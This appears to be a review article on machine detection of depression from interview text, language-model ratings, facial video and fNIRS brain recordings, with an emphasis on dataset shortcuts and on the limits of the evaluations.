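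The tendency to recall general rather than specific memories partly outlasts depression. Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced specificity and increased overgenerality of autobiographical memory persist as cognitive vulnerabilities*, compared people who had recovered from depression with people who had never had it. The recovered group still recalled fewer specific memories (a standardised difference of −0.31, from 15 studies) and more general ones (0.25, from nine). A model that relied on how vague people's memories were could therefore keep flagging them after they recovered.

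### From counting words to asking a language model

Most systems now train a classifier on embeddings, the usual name for the features a foundation model extracts from text. Embeddings place passages with similar meanings close together. Other systems prompt a large language model to judge the transcript directly, without training a classifier. Few still rely on counting words from a list.

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, compared an embedding-based classifier with a prompted open language model, gpt-oss-120b, on E-DAIC. For the classifier, they turned each of the participant's turns into 1,792 numbers and trained a neural network on these and a few measures of timing and length. They gave the language model the whole conversation and told it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate each PHQ-8 item, add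 up the total and give a probability of depression. They tested each person with a system fitted only to the other 274 participants.

| Method | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the participant's words | 0.621 | 0.647 |
| Language model estimating the PHQ-8 | 0.686 | 0.825 |
| Both together | 0.723 | 0.768 |

The language model ranked people much better than the trained network did, although it had seen no labelled E-DAIC interviews. But its probabilities were low, so the best threshold was about 0.15, and Ishikawa and Duke needed the labels to find it. Their results also imply that 86 participants were depressed, while Mandal and colleagues count 66, which is another mismatch between E-DAIC papers.

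Some newer systems break the task into parts. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dep-LLM* that a language model given a long interview and a single question tends to produce one overall impression, such as "a generally positive outlook", and miss the few telling remarks. Their method first extracts what the person said about family, work, mental state and medical history, then assesses each theme separately. It gives more weight to explanations that the model generated with less uncertainty about each next word. On DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, the method outperformed asking a single direct question for nearly all of the 21 models they tried.

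The source of the text may affect accuracy more than the type of classifier does. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled 43 studies and found an average accuracy of 0.80. Accuracy was 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.75 for open-ended questions and 0.70 for exchanges with a therapist, though only two studies covered the last. Fisher and colleagues tested possible reasons for the variation between studies one at a time. Only the source of the text was significant, explaining 13.6% of the variation, while the type of classifier and the way it represented the text were not. The averages are probably too high, because Fisher and colleagues used the best model from each study. In the 16 studies where accuracy could be calculated separately for the depressed and non-depressed groups, the average of the two was 0.71.

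### What if the interview asks about the symptoms?

Structured interviews may give the best results because they ask people directly about the symptoms that the model has to predict. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) used clinical trial recordings of clinicians following a script for the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, a ten-item measure of depression severity. One language model sorted each transcript into ten symptom segments, and a smaller one rated each segment from 0 to 6. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.867 with those of expert reviewers. But the reviewers rated the same interviews, in which patients answered the scale's own questions.

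Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much this overlap helps. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice. One interview covered life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The other went through the DSM-5 symptoms of depression and produced a count of the symptoms present. Language models then estimated that count from each transcript separately.

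GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated at 0.90 with the real score when it was given the symptom interview and at 0.57 when it was given the life history. When Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately, the symptom interview no longer had an advantage, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.55 for the life history. The researchers conclude that the 0.90 measures reliability, meaning how well a second rater agrees with the first about the same answers. It does not measure how well the model would detect depression from another conversation.

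The 0.57 is still a good result by the standards of psychology, but it isn't clear evidence that the model detected a depressed style of speaking. The life-history interview asked about sleep, appetite and mental health, and the passages the model cited as evidence included "I do have a lot of chronic fatigue" and an account of suicidal thoughts. Some participants evidently volunteered their symptoms. The model also identified individual symptoms poorly, with a precision of 0.37, partly because it treated distress that people had already got over as current.

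### Dense and light parts of the same interview

Ishikawa and Duke tested the effect of symptom talk within a single interview. They used a smaller language model, gpt-oss-20b, to rate each chunk of a participant's speech in E-DAIC from 0 (nothing related to depression) to 3 (strong, direct or repeated mention of it). The model also labelled whether the person was talking about themselves, talking about someone else or denying a symptom. It could use neighbouring text only to work out what the chunk referred to.

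From these ratings they built a symptom-dense slice and a symptom-light slice for each person, leaving out the chunks in between. Each slice needed at least ten seconds of the participant's speech. They then ran depression models on both slices and calculated, for each person i,

shift_i = p_i(dense) − p_i(light)

where p is the model's probability that the person is depressed. Both slices come from the same interview, so the person's age, sex and diagnosis cannot explain a difference between them.

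Averaged over five training runs, the text model's probability rose by 0.422 on the dense slices, while the audio model's changed by −0.004. For the 132 people who had both slices in both signals, the text shift exceeded the audio shift by 0.409. Ishikawa and Duke tested whether this could be chance by randomly reversing the sign of each person's gap 5,000 times. The p-value was 0.0002 in every run, about the lowest that 5,000 reversals can produce.

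A text model should give a person a higher score when they talk about hopelessness than when they talk about travel, but the size of the shift is striking. A rise of 0.42 would take a person from 0.30 to 0.72, across the usual threshold of 0.5, so the decision could depend on which topics came up.

The flat audio result is harder to interpret. The audio model may detect something in the voice that stays constant whatever the topic, or it may have learned very little about depression and given everyone similar scores. Ishikawa and Duke report the shifts only for all participants together, so it's unknown whether talking about symptoms raised depressed people's scores more than other people's. They acknowledge that the exact size of the shift depends on the rating scheme.

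### Predicting depression from the interviewer's questions

A model can pick up talk about symptoms from the interviewer's words alone. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model on only the questions and comments of Ellie, an animated interviewer with 191 fixed lines to choose from. The Longformer, a language model built for long documents, takes account of word order and context. The graph convolutional network (GCN) links interviews to the words they contain and works more like a keyword detector.

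On the 35 development interviews, the GCN scored a macro-F1 of 0.88 from Ellie's lines and 0.85 from the participants' words. Flagging a person only when both versions did raised the score to 0.90, then the highest for text alone on this dataset. Burdisso and colleagues built that system to show how much the questions reveal.

This is because Ellie's questions depended on the participant's answers. She could ask anyone about a past diagnosis of depression, but a "yes" led to follow-ups such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now". A model could therefore classify participants just by detecting the follow-ups. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's lines, where most of these questions fall, did as well as one trained on all of them (0.84), while one trained on the first half scored only 0.60.

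Watawana and colleagues extended the experiment to E-DAIC and to ANDROIDS, in which human interviewers spoke Italian and were told to say as little as possible. The table gives macro-F1 for models trained on only one speaker's words.

| Interviews scored | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | GCN | 0.93 | 0.97 |
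| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | GCN | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | GCN | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS is remarkable for a model that was given none of the participants' words. The model seems to have relied on questions about family, work and the past week, but it is unclear why those should differ so much between patients and controls. Watawana and colleagues treated all audio outside the participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it automatically. In E-DAIC, this produced the line "Thanks for watching!", which the software probably generated from silence. If that happened often, the "interviewer's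 words" would also reflect how long people paused, which may partly explain the difference.

On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer scored much higher with the participants' words than with those of Ellie, the interviewer (0.68 against 0.53), while the GCN still scored slightly higher with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). The test set has 47 people, so one or two of them could account for the GCN's three-point gap. Both GCN scores were also 26 points lower than on the development set. The interviewer's questions clearly can reveal the label, but they do so less reliably for new people than the development scores suggest.

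This casts doubt on papers that credit "context" for the improvement when a system uses both speakers' words. The doubt applies less directly to the language model in Ishikawa and Duke's comparison, which also received the interviewer's side of the conversation. Nobody had trained that model on E-DAIC labels, so it could not have learned which of Ellie's lines go with depression in that dataset, though it could still have used what a question about therapy implies.

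### Is it cheating to use what people disclose?

Ishikawa and Duke write, with good reason, that a signal tied to talk about symptoms is "not necessarily invalid". Only the patient can report low mood, guilt and thoughts of death. Clinicians diagnose depression largely by asking about these experiences, so a system that ignored the answers would discard the best evidence available.

The interviewer's follow-up questions are weaker evidence, because they reveal an answer only indirectly and only while the interviewer keeps to the same script. They also tend to concern the past, whereas the PHQ-8 covers the last two weeks. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues reproduce, Ellie asked about diagnosis and therapy, and the participant described treatment that began at about age ten and ended in their teens.

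Even with first-hand disclosure, a language model may add little beyond a questionnaire. In Li and colleagues' sample, the nine-item PHQ-9 correlated at 0.58 with the symptom interview, while GPT-4 Turbo, using an entire life-history interview, reached 0.57. The model would be more useful where the conversation is happening anyway, such as at a first appointment, and nobody has given the patient a questionnaire.

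Transcript analysis would be least useful for people who don't disclose their symptoms because they feel ashamed, fear the consequences or don't recognise the symptoms. One participant in Li and colleagues' study said they ate healthily and weren't picky, and the model reasonably inferred that their appetite was normal. In the symptom interview, the same person reported a change in appetite over the past two weeks. Better language understanding would not have caught this, because the information wasn't in the transcript.

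The usual tests can hide this weakness. Someone who conceals symptoms from an interviewer may well conceal them on the PHQ-8 too. The dataset then labels that person "not depressed", and a text model's prediction of "not depressed" is counted as correct. A clinician's diagnosis is a better label, though clinicians also depend on what patients tell them.

Signals that don't depend on the topic, such as the voice, might help with these people, but none of the studies here tested that. A study could test it on patients whom a clinician has diagnosed with depression but who score low on a questionnaire. MODMA and CMDC include both diagnoses and questionnaire scores, but they have only 50 depressed participants between them, and probably few of those played down their symptoms.

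## What do the face and head on video carry?

People who play down their symptoms can choose their words, but they may have less control over how often they smile or where they look. Video could reveal signs that a transcript misses. But a camera also records a person's age, clothes and surroundings, and a model can learn from those as easily as from facial expressions.

### From frames to numbers

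Most research on facial expression uses the Facial Action Coding System, which describes expressions as combinations of small muscle movements called action units (AUs). AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips and AU6 raises the cheeks. Together they make the smile psychologists usually regard as genuine. AU4 lowers the brow, AU15 pulls the lip corners down and AU14 tightens them into dimples.

Coding these movements by hand is slow, so many depression studies use a free program called OpenFace. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (2025) describes the steps. The software splits the video into 30 frames per second and finds 68 points on the face in each frame, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It moves these points to a standard position to reduce the effect of camera placement, and it estimates the action units, the direction of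 gaze and the angle of the head. In every frame, it rates the strength of each action unit from 0 (absent) to 5 (*Evoked emotions in anorexia nervosa*).

Video of a half-hour interview contains more than 50,000 frames, which researchers have to condense. *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression* averaged each action unit over the whole interview, so one broad smile can produce the same average as several faint ones. Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, kept more detail by calculating 293 numbers per session, including the extremes and spread of each action unit, the speed and acceleration of the head, and the blink rate.

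The estimates contain errors. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* cites an average agreement of 0.73 between OpenFace and human coders, where 1 would be perfect. In a study described in *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*, OpenFace detected several action units in older Koreans who were keeping a neutral expression. The software could therefore record a naturally low brow as a frown. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's typical expression, but that would also remove a frown that someone wore throughout the interview.

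Features from a large video model have no such definitions. Chen and colleagues took theirs from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about almost any picture, so its internal numbers have to represent clothing, age and furniture as well as expressions. They kept only each number's highest value over time, which discards the order and duration of events.

### Do depressed people smile less and move less?

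Clinical theories make different predictions about the face and head. Loss of pleasure should reduce smiling, while blunted emotion should reduce all expressions, including sad ones. Psychomotor retardation, which may also slow speech, should make head movements smaller and slower. According to the social withdrawal hypothesis, depressed people use their faces to keep others at a distance, so they should show fewer friendly expressions and more unfriendly ones.

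Of the signals from the face and head, reduced smiling has the best support. In *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning*, Kayış, Çelik and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 Turkish outpatients with MDD and 41 healthy controls of similar age and sex. A psychiatrist had confirmed each diagnosis after a structured interview, and the study excluded anyone who had recently taken psychiatric medication. The interviewing clinician wore glasses with a built-in camera, so participants who looked at the clinician also looked towards the lens.

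In each 30-second segment, patients looked at the clinician for an average of 13.5 seconds and controls for 19.2 (d = −1.16). Patients also smiled for less time. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen control smiled longer than a randomly chosen patient in about 68% of such pairs, close to the 69% for negative emotion words.

The setup may explain some of this. Some of the controls worked at the hospital and may have felt more at ease with a clinician. The interviewer also asked how participants had been feeling, and the depressed participants probably had less reason to smile as they answered.

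Studies that show everyone the same film avoid that problem. *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony discriminate melancholic from non-melancholic* recorded depressed people watching a stand-up comedian. Those with melancholic depression, a subtype with a marked loss of pleasure, had lower activity in six action units involved in smiling than those with non-melancholic depression. *OpenAHBU* (2026) cites a study in which patients with MDD smiled less intensely than healthy controls at pictures and cartoons.

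Smiling may also return with recovery, though the evidence is thin. *Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response*, a systematic review, found that facial changes varied widely between studies. The only change seen repeatedly as depression improved was more smiling or mouth movement, in four of 18 studies.

The main evidence for social withdrawal comes from Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2014), who filmed depressed patients at several interviews during treatment for *Nonverbal Social Withdrawal in Depression*. When symptoms were severe, patients smiled less (AU12), pulled their lip corners down less (AU15) and dimpled more (AU14). Girard and colleagues class the first two as expressions that bring people closer and dimpling as one that does not. This pattern fits social withdrawal better than general blunting, which would have reduced all three.

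The dimpling and smiling results are both uncertain. In *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system*, people with depressive symptoms dimpled less than controls, and in the comedy study, patients with melancholic depression dimpled less than the other patients. Guan and Yin (2026), in *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, point out that Girard and colleagues' smiling result was statistically significant when people coded the videos but not when software did.

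Findings on head movement conflict too. Patients in Girard and colleagues' study moved their heads less, and more slowly, when their symptoms were severe, while Kayış and colleagues found no difference between patients and controls. But the camera Kayış and colleagues used moved with the clinician's head, which probably made the measurement noisier. *Multimodal Depression Detection in Mother-Child Interactions and Patient-Clinician Interviews* reports less head acceleration in depressed mothers than in other mothers while discussing a problem with their child.

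That difference did not help a classifier much. Bilalpur and colleagues tested 148 mothers on the same kind of task, 73 of whom had been treated for depression and had current symptoms. A classifier using measures of face and head dynamics had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.47, no better than chance. The same measures reached 0.625 in interviews between patients and clinicians.

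Some researchers study how the two people in an interview move together. *Dynamics of following and leading* analysed 114 pairs in diagnostic interviews and found that the more depressed people were, the less often they led movements that the clinician then matched. But Bhatia, Goecke and colleagues (2019), in *Automated measurement of head movement synchrony during dyadic depression severity interviews*, found that coordination between patients' and therapists' head movements did not change with severity.

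### Why do the studies disagree?

Camera position is one likely reason that head-posture results differ between datasets. Software measures the angle of the head relative to the lens, so a camera above eye level makes everyone appear to look down. Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *EDA*, counted recordings with a downward head posture in two social-media datasets. In D-Vlog, 92.9% of the recordings labelled depressed contained one, compared with 82.0% of the others. In LMVD, the figures were 21.8% and 22.0%.

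The gap between the datasets is therefore at least 60 percentage points, while the largest gap between depressed and non-depressed people is 11. Fu and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a cue depends on the dataset. The gap between datasets seems more likely to come from differences in how people film themselves than from differences in mood.

The camera's position may also have affected Bilalpur and colleagues' results. It was close to the patient's line of sight in the patient interviews, but outside the mother's line of sight in the mother-child sessions. The two settings also differed in the task, the definition of depression and the sex of the participants, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences affected the results.

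Poor lighting and blocked views also cause errors. Kayış and colleagues kept the lighting within a narrow range and still had to exclude some participants because of poor recordings. Many systems skip frames in which they can't find the face reliably. Guan and Yin warn that skipping frames biases the result if it happens more often with people who have severe symptoms. When someone looks at the floor or covers their face, the system may skip the most informative frames.

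Medication can change movement independently of depression. Kayış and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding medicated patients. In the study of 114 pairs, the link between severity and leading movements remained after the researchers controlled for medication. Medication is harder to rule out as a cause when researchers follow patients through treatment, because any drug effects, familiarity with the interviewer and recovery can change at the same time.

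Culture probably matters, but its effect is hard to isolate because studies from different countries also use different tasks and equipment. The software may add further differences. The study of medical lectures cites evidence that OpenFace is generally accurate on Japanese faces, but accuracy varied between action units and the sample was small.

### Talking moves the face

Speaking parts the lips (AU25) and drops the jaw (AU26), and some vowels stretch the mouth much as a smile does. Someone who pauses more will therefore have different facial measurements even if their expression is the same. In C-MIND, patients averaged 392 words in 172 seconds of speech and controls 519 words in 125 seconds. At those averages, patients spoke at little more than half the controls' rate, a difference that a video model could detect from the mouth alone.

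Some apparent facial signs of depression may partly reflect speech. *OpenAHBU* describes a three-year study of adolescent girls who had never been depressed, in which stronger brow lowering and jaw dropping during an interview were associated with later depression. The jaw result might partly reflect how much the girls talked. *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization* (Cohen, Richter and colleagues, 2023) includes the speed of the lower lip and jaw among its facial features. These speeds largely reflect articulation, so they overlap with what a microphone records.

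Differences in how much people talked don't explain every finding. In Kayış and colleagues' study, patients and controls said a similar number of words per segment (43.0 and 45.9) and were silent for a similar share of the time, yet the patients smiled less. The people watching the comedian weren't being interviewed.

Researchers could separate the two influences by analysing only the stretches when a person is listening, or only the upper half of the face. Guan and Yin recommend the more practical test of comparing a system that includes video with audio-only, text-only and audio-text systems on the same people. If video merely repeats the timing of speech, it should add little to a system that already has good audio.

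### Expression or appearance?

In C-MIND, the large-model video features scored higher than the OpenFace features in 17 of 18 combinations of task and classifier. They may capture subtle expressions that OpenFace misses, but they could also pick up differences in appearance, such as age. The patients and controls have similar average ages (33.5 and 32.5), but the patients' ages vary more (standard deviation 16.5 years against 10.9), so a model could gain an advantage by recognising very young or old faces. The background is a less likely shortcut, since everyone sat in a controlled laboratory.

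Bilalpur and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In the patient interviews, action units and head movement together gave a balanced accuracy of 0.634, against 0.583 for features from a large face model. Among the mothers, the scores were 0.623 and 0.597, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike Qwen2.5-VL, the face model was specialised for action units, and its developers had trained it to suppress identity information. Its lower scores are therefore consistent with the idea that appearance helps general-purpose models, but this isn't proof, because the people and classifiers also differed.

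*Expresso-AI* (Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of a shortcut in another dataset, AVEC 2014, in which people read aloud and answer questions. Moreno and colleagues trained a video model to predict scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with a maximum of 63, and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Smiling went with lower predicted severity, as expected, but headsets and microphones also had a strong influence. Moreno and colleagues think people wearing them in the training videos tended to have higher depression scores. They had already cropped the videos tightly around the face, so removing the background wasn't enough to prevent the shortcut.

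Three controls would help to distinguish expression from appearance:

- **Action units alone.** This removes clothing and furniture, but not all traces of identity. *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding* (2024) found that an ordinary action-unit detector learns to recognise the people in its training data. Even perfect measurements would carry some identity, because people can recognise individuals from facial motion alone, according to research that *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) reviews.
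- **A blurred background.** If the score falls, the model was using the room. This test leaves age, hair and headsets untouched.
- **One still frame with a neutral expression.** A still frame contains no movement, so a model that does nearly as well with it as with the whole video must depend mainly on appearance.

No depression study seems to have published all three tests on the same people. The comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Bilalpur and colleagues cover part of the first. The closest evidence for the third is Moreno and colleagues' comparison of their video models with DepressNet, an earlier model that works from still images. On AVEC 2014, DepressNet's average error was 6.60 points and the best video model's was 6.63. The video model did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily (8.54 against 8.88), but Moreno and colleagues had picked it from eight versions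 based on test scores.

Motion therefore seems to have added little, although a model that uses many still images of a person can register how often they smile. Guan and Yin also describe a system that used only pulse, estimated from tiny changes in skin colour, and had an average error of 7.44 points on AVEC 2014. That is within a point of the two errors above, even though the system did not measure expression. Another system they describe had a much lower error, 5.11. Guan and Yin add that the dataset's official split separates sessions but may not separate people, so a system could also lower its error by recognising faces.

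Appearance can be a valid clue to depression. Clinicians notice exhaustion and neglected grooming, and a video model might reasonably use them too. But the model's score doesn't show whether it relied on those signs or on an irrelevant detail such as a headset.

Filming the same people while they are depressed and again after they recover would be a stronger test, because their age and facial structure would hardly change. Bilalpur and colleagues' patient interviews are close to this design. All 50 patients began with a diagnosis of depression, and later sessions counted as "not depressed" if the clinician's severity rating had fallen below the cut-off, so many patients probably appear under both labels. The best balanced accuracy was only 0.634. The loss of appearance cues may explain only part of the low accuracy, because telling a depressed patient from a partly recovered one is also harder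 than telling a patient from a healthy volunteer.

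## What do recordings of brain activity carry?

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen in the brain using only a cap or headband fitted with lights and sensors. Much of its appeal is that people can't deliberately set this oxygen level, whereas they can hold back what they say and, to some extent, how much they smile. The result still depends on cooperation, because participants usually have to come up with words during the recording, and someone who is tired or not trying may produce a weaker signal for that reason alone.

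### How light through the scalp measures brain activity

Near-infrared light passes through skin and bone much better than visible light. A source on the scalp emits it, and a detector about 3 cm away picks up the small fraction that scatters back out. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in red blood cells, absorbs some of the light along the way. Each source-detector pair is called a channel.

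Haemoglobin with oxygen and haemoglobin without it absorb different wavelengths to different degrees. Below about 800 nanometres the deoxygenated form absorbs more, and above that the oxygenated form does. A device that uses one wavelength on each side, such as 730 and 850 nanometres, can therefore separate the two with the modified Beer–Lambert law:

ΔA(λ) = [ε_HbO(λ) × ΔC_HbO + ε_HbR(λ) × ΔC_HbR] × d × DPF(λ)

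- ΔA(λ) is the change in absorbance at wavelength λ since the start of the recording. It is a base-10 logarithm, so a rise of 0.3 means that half as much light reaches the detector.
- ε_HbO(λ) and ε_HbR(λ) are known constants for how strongly oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin absorb that wavelength.
- ΔC_HbO and ΔC_HbR are the changes in their concentrations, which are the two unknowns.
- d is the distance between source and detector.
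- DPF(λ), the differential pathlength factor, corrects for scattering, which makes the light's real path several times longer than d.

Two wavelengths give two equations, which the software solves for the two unknowns. The results are changes from baseline, not absolute levels. The calculation also assumes that the concentration changes evenly along the whole path, although most of that path runs through scalp and skull. Many devices don't estimate the path length and instead report concentration multiplied by distance, so a thick skull can be mistaken for a weak brain response. Hoshi (2025) writes in *Potential of optical diagnosis in the field of psychiatry* that the technique has remained almost entirely a research tool because tissue haemoglobin is difficult to measure selectively and quantitatively.

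fNIRS measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons use, so oxygenated haemoglobin rises and the deoxygenated form falls slightly. Most studies analyse the oxygenated form because it changes more. The rise starts a second or two after the neurons become active and takes several more seconds to peak, which is too slow to follow individual words. With 3 cm between source and detector, the light reaches only the outermost part of the brain, so fNIRS can't record deep structures involved in emotion, such as the amygdala.

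### A smaller rise during verbal fluency

The standard experiment takes under three minutes. Husain, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Validating a functional near-infrared spectroscopy diagnostic paradigm for Major Depressive Disorder*, asked people to repeat "A, B, C, D, E" for 30 seconds, name words beginning with given letters for 60 seconds, and then repeat the five letters for 70 seconds. Because people talk throughout, subtracting the signal recorded during repetition from the signal recorded during word naming should remove some of the effect of speaking.

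Researchers usually reduce each response to two numbers. The integral value is the area under the oxygenated-haemoglobin curve during the task, and so measures the size of the response. The centroid value measures its timing:

centroid = Σ t × S⁺(t) / Σ S⁺(t)

Here t is time and S⁺(t) is the signal at that time, with negative values set to zero. A response that builds up late, or persists after the task ends, has a higher centroid.

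Oxygenated haemoglobin over the frontal lobes rises during a verbal fluency task in healthy people, and typically rises less in people with MDD. *Probing depression, schizophrenia, and other psychiatric disorders using fNIRS* (Yeung and Lin, 2021) reviewed 121 studies of psychiatric patients, not all of them depressed. Patients had a significantly smaller response than healthy controls in 82% of the studies but produced significantly fewer words in only 49%, so in some studies the brain measure detected a group difference that the word count missed.

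Counting significant results exaggerates how consistent a finding is, because studies with null results are less likely to be published and a 52-channel device offers many chances to find a difference. But Yeung and Lin also pooled effect sizes, and again found a weaker response across the frontal and temporal regions in depression.

The cause of the weaker response is unknown. Depressed people may use the frontal cortex less during the task, or put in less effort. Their blood vessels may also respond less to the same amount of neural activity. Husain and colleagues mention post-mortem and animal evidence that the cells that maintain the blood response lose some of their function in depression.

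### Can the response identify individual patients?

Husain and colleagues recorded brain activity in 105 patients with MDD and 105 healthy controls in Singapore, matched for age and sex. The patients' average response was smaller than the controls' by 0.67 standard deviations in the frontal region and 0.98 in the temporal region. The best cut-off for the frontal signal correctly classified 75.2% of patients and 74.3% of controls, and the best cut-off for the temporal signal correctly classified 76.5% and 76.7%. The AUC was 0.76 for the frontal signal and 0.82 for the temporal signal.

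Each classification used a single number, so there was little room for overfitting. But the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same people they used to calculate the percentages, and their cut-offs were lower than those in an earlier Japanese study. The results depend heavily on the cut-off. Moving the frontal one from 51 to 80 would have raised sensitivity to 83% and lowered specificity to 55%.

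Machine learning can use many features at once. In *Machine learning classification of fNIRS signals in patients with major depressive disorder*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 98 patients and 51 controls at rest and during a Chinese fluency task. They measured the size of the response and functional connectivity, meaning how closely the signals from two regions rise and fall together. They compared five classifiers using nested cross-validation, which tests each model on people whose data were not used to tune it.

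The best classifier, a support vector machine, had an AUC of 0.867, while the other four ranged from 0.720 to 0.778. It identified 91.8% of patients but correctly classified only 68.6% of controls, wrongly flagging 16 of the 51. These figures are slightly inflated because Shan and colleagues chose both the best classifier and its threshold using the outer-loop results. They had no data from a second hospital to test it on.

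Connectivity contributed more to the predictions than the size of the response did, but findings conflict on whether stronger or weaker connectivity indicates depression. In Shan and colleagues' model, stronger connectivity generally pushed the prediction towards depression. Dong, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Prefrontal Functional Connectivity During the Verbal Fluency Task*, found weaker connectivity in Korean patients, with an average correlation between regions of 0.49, against 0.68 in controls. The two studies used different devices, tasks and regions. The most influential feature in Shan and colleagues' model, a connection between two regions at rest, relied on only three of the device's channels, so poor contact at one of them could have altered it.

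*fNIRS-Driven Depression Recognition Based on Cross-Modal Data Augmentation* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher score, an accuracy of 0.905, from a neural network trained on recordings converted into images of brain activation. But the dataset had only 96 people, 17 of them not depressed according to the PHQ-9. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with two errors in a test set of 21 people, 14 depressed and 7 not. In a test set of that size, one more error would have lowered the accuracy by nearly five points. Shao and colleagues had also compared four networks and several settings.

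### Does the response shrink as depression gets worse?

Husain and colleagues found no association between either region's response and their patients' Hamilton scores, length of illness, medication or number of words produced. The study therefore provides no evidence that the response is weaker in people with more severe depression.

A much larger study reached a similar result for the Hamilton scale. In *Shared functional impairment in the prefrontal cortex affects symptom severity*, Koike, Sakakibara and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings of 1,200 people, 394 of them with MDD. The recordings were made at the University of Tokyo on one type of machine over more than a decade. In the MDD group, brain activity was unrelated to Hamilton scores in the main regression analysis. Activity in several regions was weakly related, with coefficients of about 0.10 to 0.17, to the Global Assessment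 of Functioning, a clinician's rating that covers work and social life as well as symptoms.

Other studies do report a link with symptoms. Husain and colleagues cite Kawano and colleagues, who found weaker frontal responses in patients with higher Hamilton scores, but their sample included various psychiatric disorders. Shang, Li and Huang (2022), in *Functional near-infrared diffuse optical spectroscopy (fNIRS) to explore mental health*, summarise a study by Ishii and colleagues that used shiritori, a Japanese game in which each word must start with the last sound of the previous one. That study also linked smaller responses to higher Hamilton scores.

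Dong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.30 between severity and the efficiency of the frontal network, a summary of how well connected its regions are. The published p-value of 0.009 fits a sample of 74, the 31 patients and 43 controls combined. A correlation of that size would not be significant in the 31 patients alone. Pooling the groups causes the same problem as in Tao and colleagues' comparison of voice scores with brain waves. The reported group difference implies a correlation of about 0.40 between efficiency and diagnosis, so severity seems to have added nothing beyond diagnosis.

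Insomnia may also obscure the relationship. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Insomniacs show greater prefrontal activation during verbal fluency task compared to non-insomniacs*, report stronger frontal responses in depressed patients with insomnia than in those without it. Insomnia adds points to the Hamilton score, so it could strengthen the frontal response even as other symptoms on the scale weaken it.

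Studies that followed patients over time also give mixed results. Husain and colleagues cite studies in which the response grew as depression improved, but only in one or two temporal channels. Koike and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which the response stayed fairly stable in MDD regardless of how symptoms changed. Treatment studies are often too small to resolve this. *Application of functional near-infrared spectroscopy in evaluating antidepressant treatment efficacy* reports a median sample of 54 and notes that several studies had no control group. If the response stays low after recovery, it may, like vague memories, indicate a vulnerability to depression more than a current episode.

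### Can fNIRS tell depression from bipolar disorder and schizophrenia?

Comparing patients with healthy volunteers is an easy test, but a psychiatrist more often needs to know whether a depressed patient has MDD, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, because the treatments differ. A weak response can't distinguish these disorders. Koike and colleagues found one in all three, and the variation within each group was greater than the differences between groups. Weak connectivity isn't specific to depression either, since *Reduced frontotemporal connectivity during a verbal fluency task* (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025) also found it in anxiety and sleep disorders.

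Japanese researchers have therefore relied on the timing of the response. Fukuda describes a study of 673 patients and 1,007 healthy people at seven hospitals in a government-funded report on the practical use of fNIRS for early psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers set a rule at one hospital and tested it at the other six. The rule classified patients with a late frontal response, measured by its centroid, as having bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, and those with an earlier response as having MDD. It was correct for 74.6% of the patients with MDD and 85.5% of those with the other two disorders.

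This design is stronger than most in the field because the test patients came from different hospitals. But the study included only patients whose diagnosis was certain, and it excluded older people and those with very mild symptoms. It also treated bipolar disorder and schizophrenia as one group. Koike and colleagues later found delayed responses in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of psychosis, but not in the 189 people with bipolar disorder. This is a serious problem for the rule, since bipolar disorder is easier to mistake for depression than schizophrenia is.

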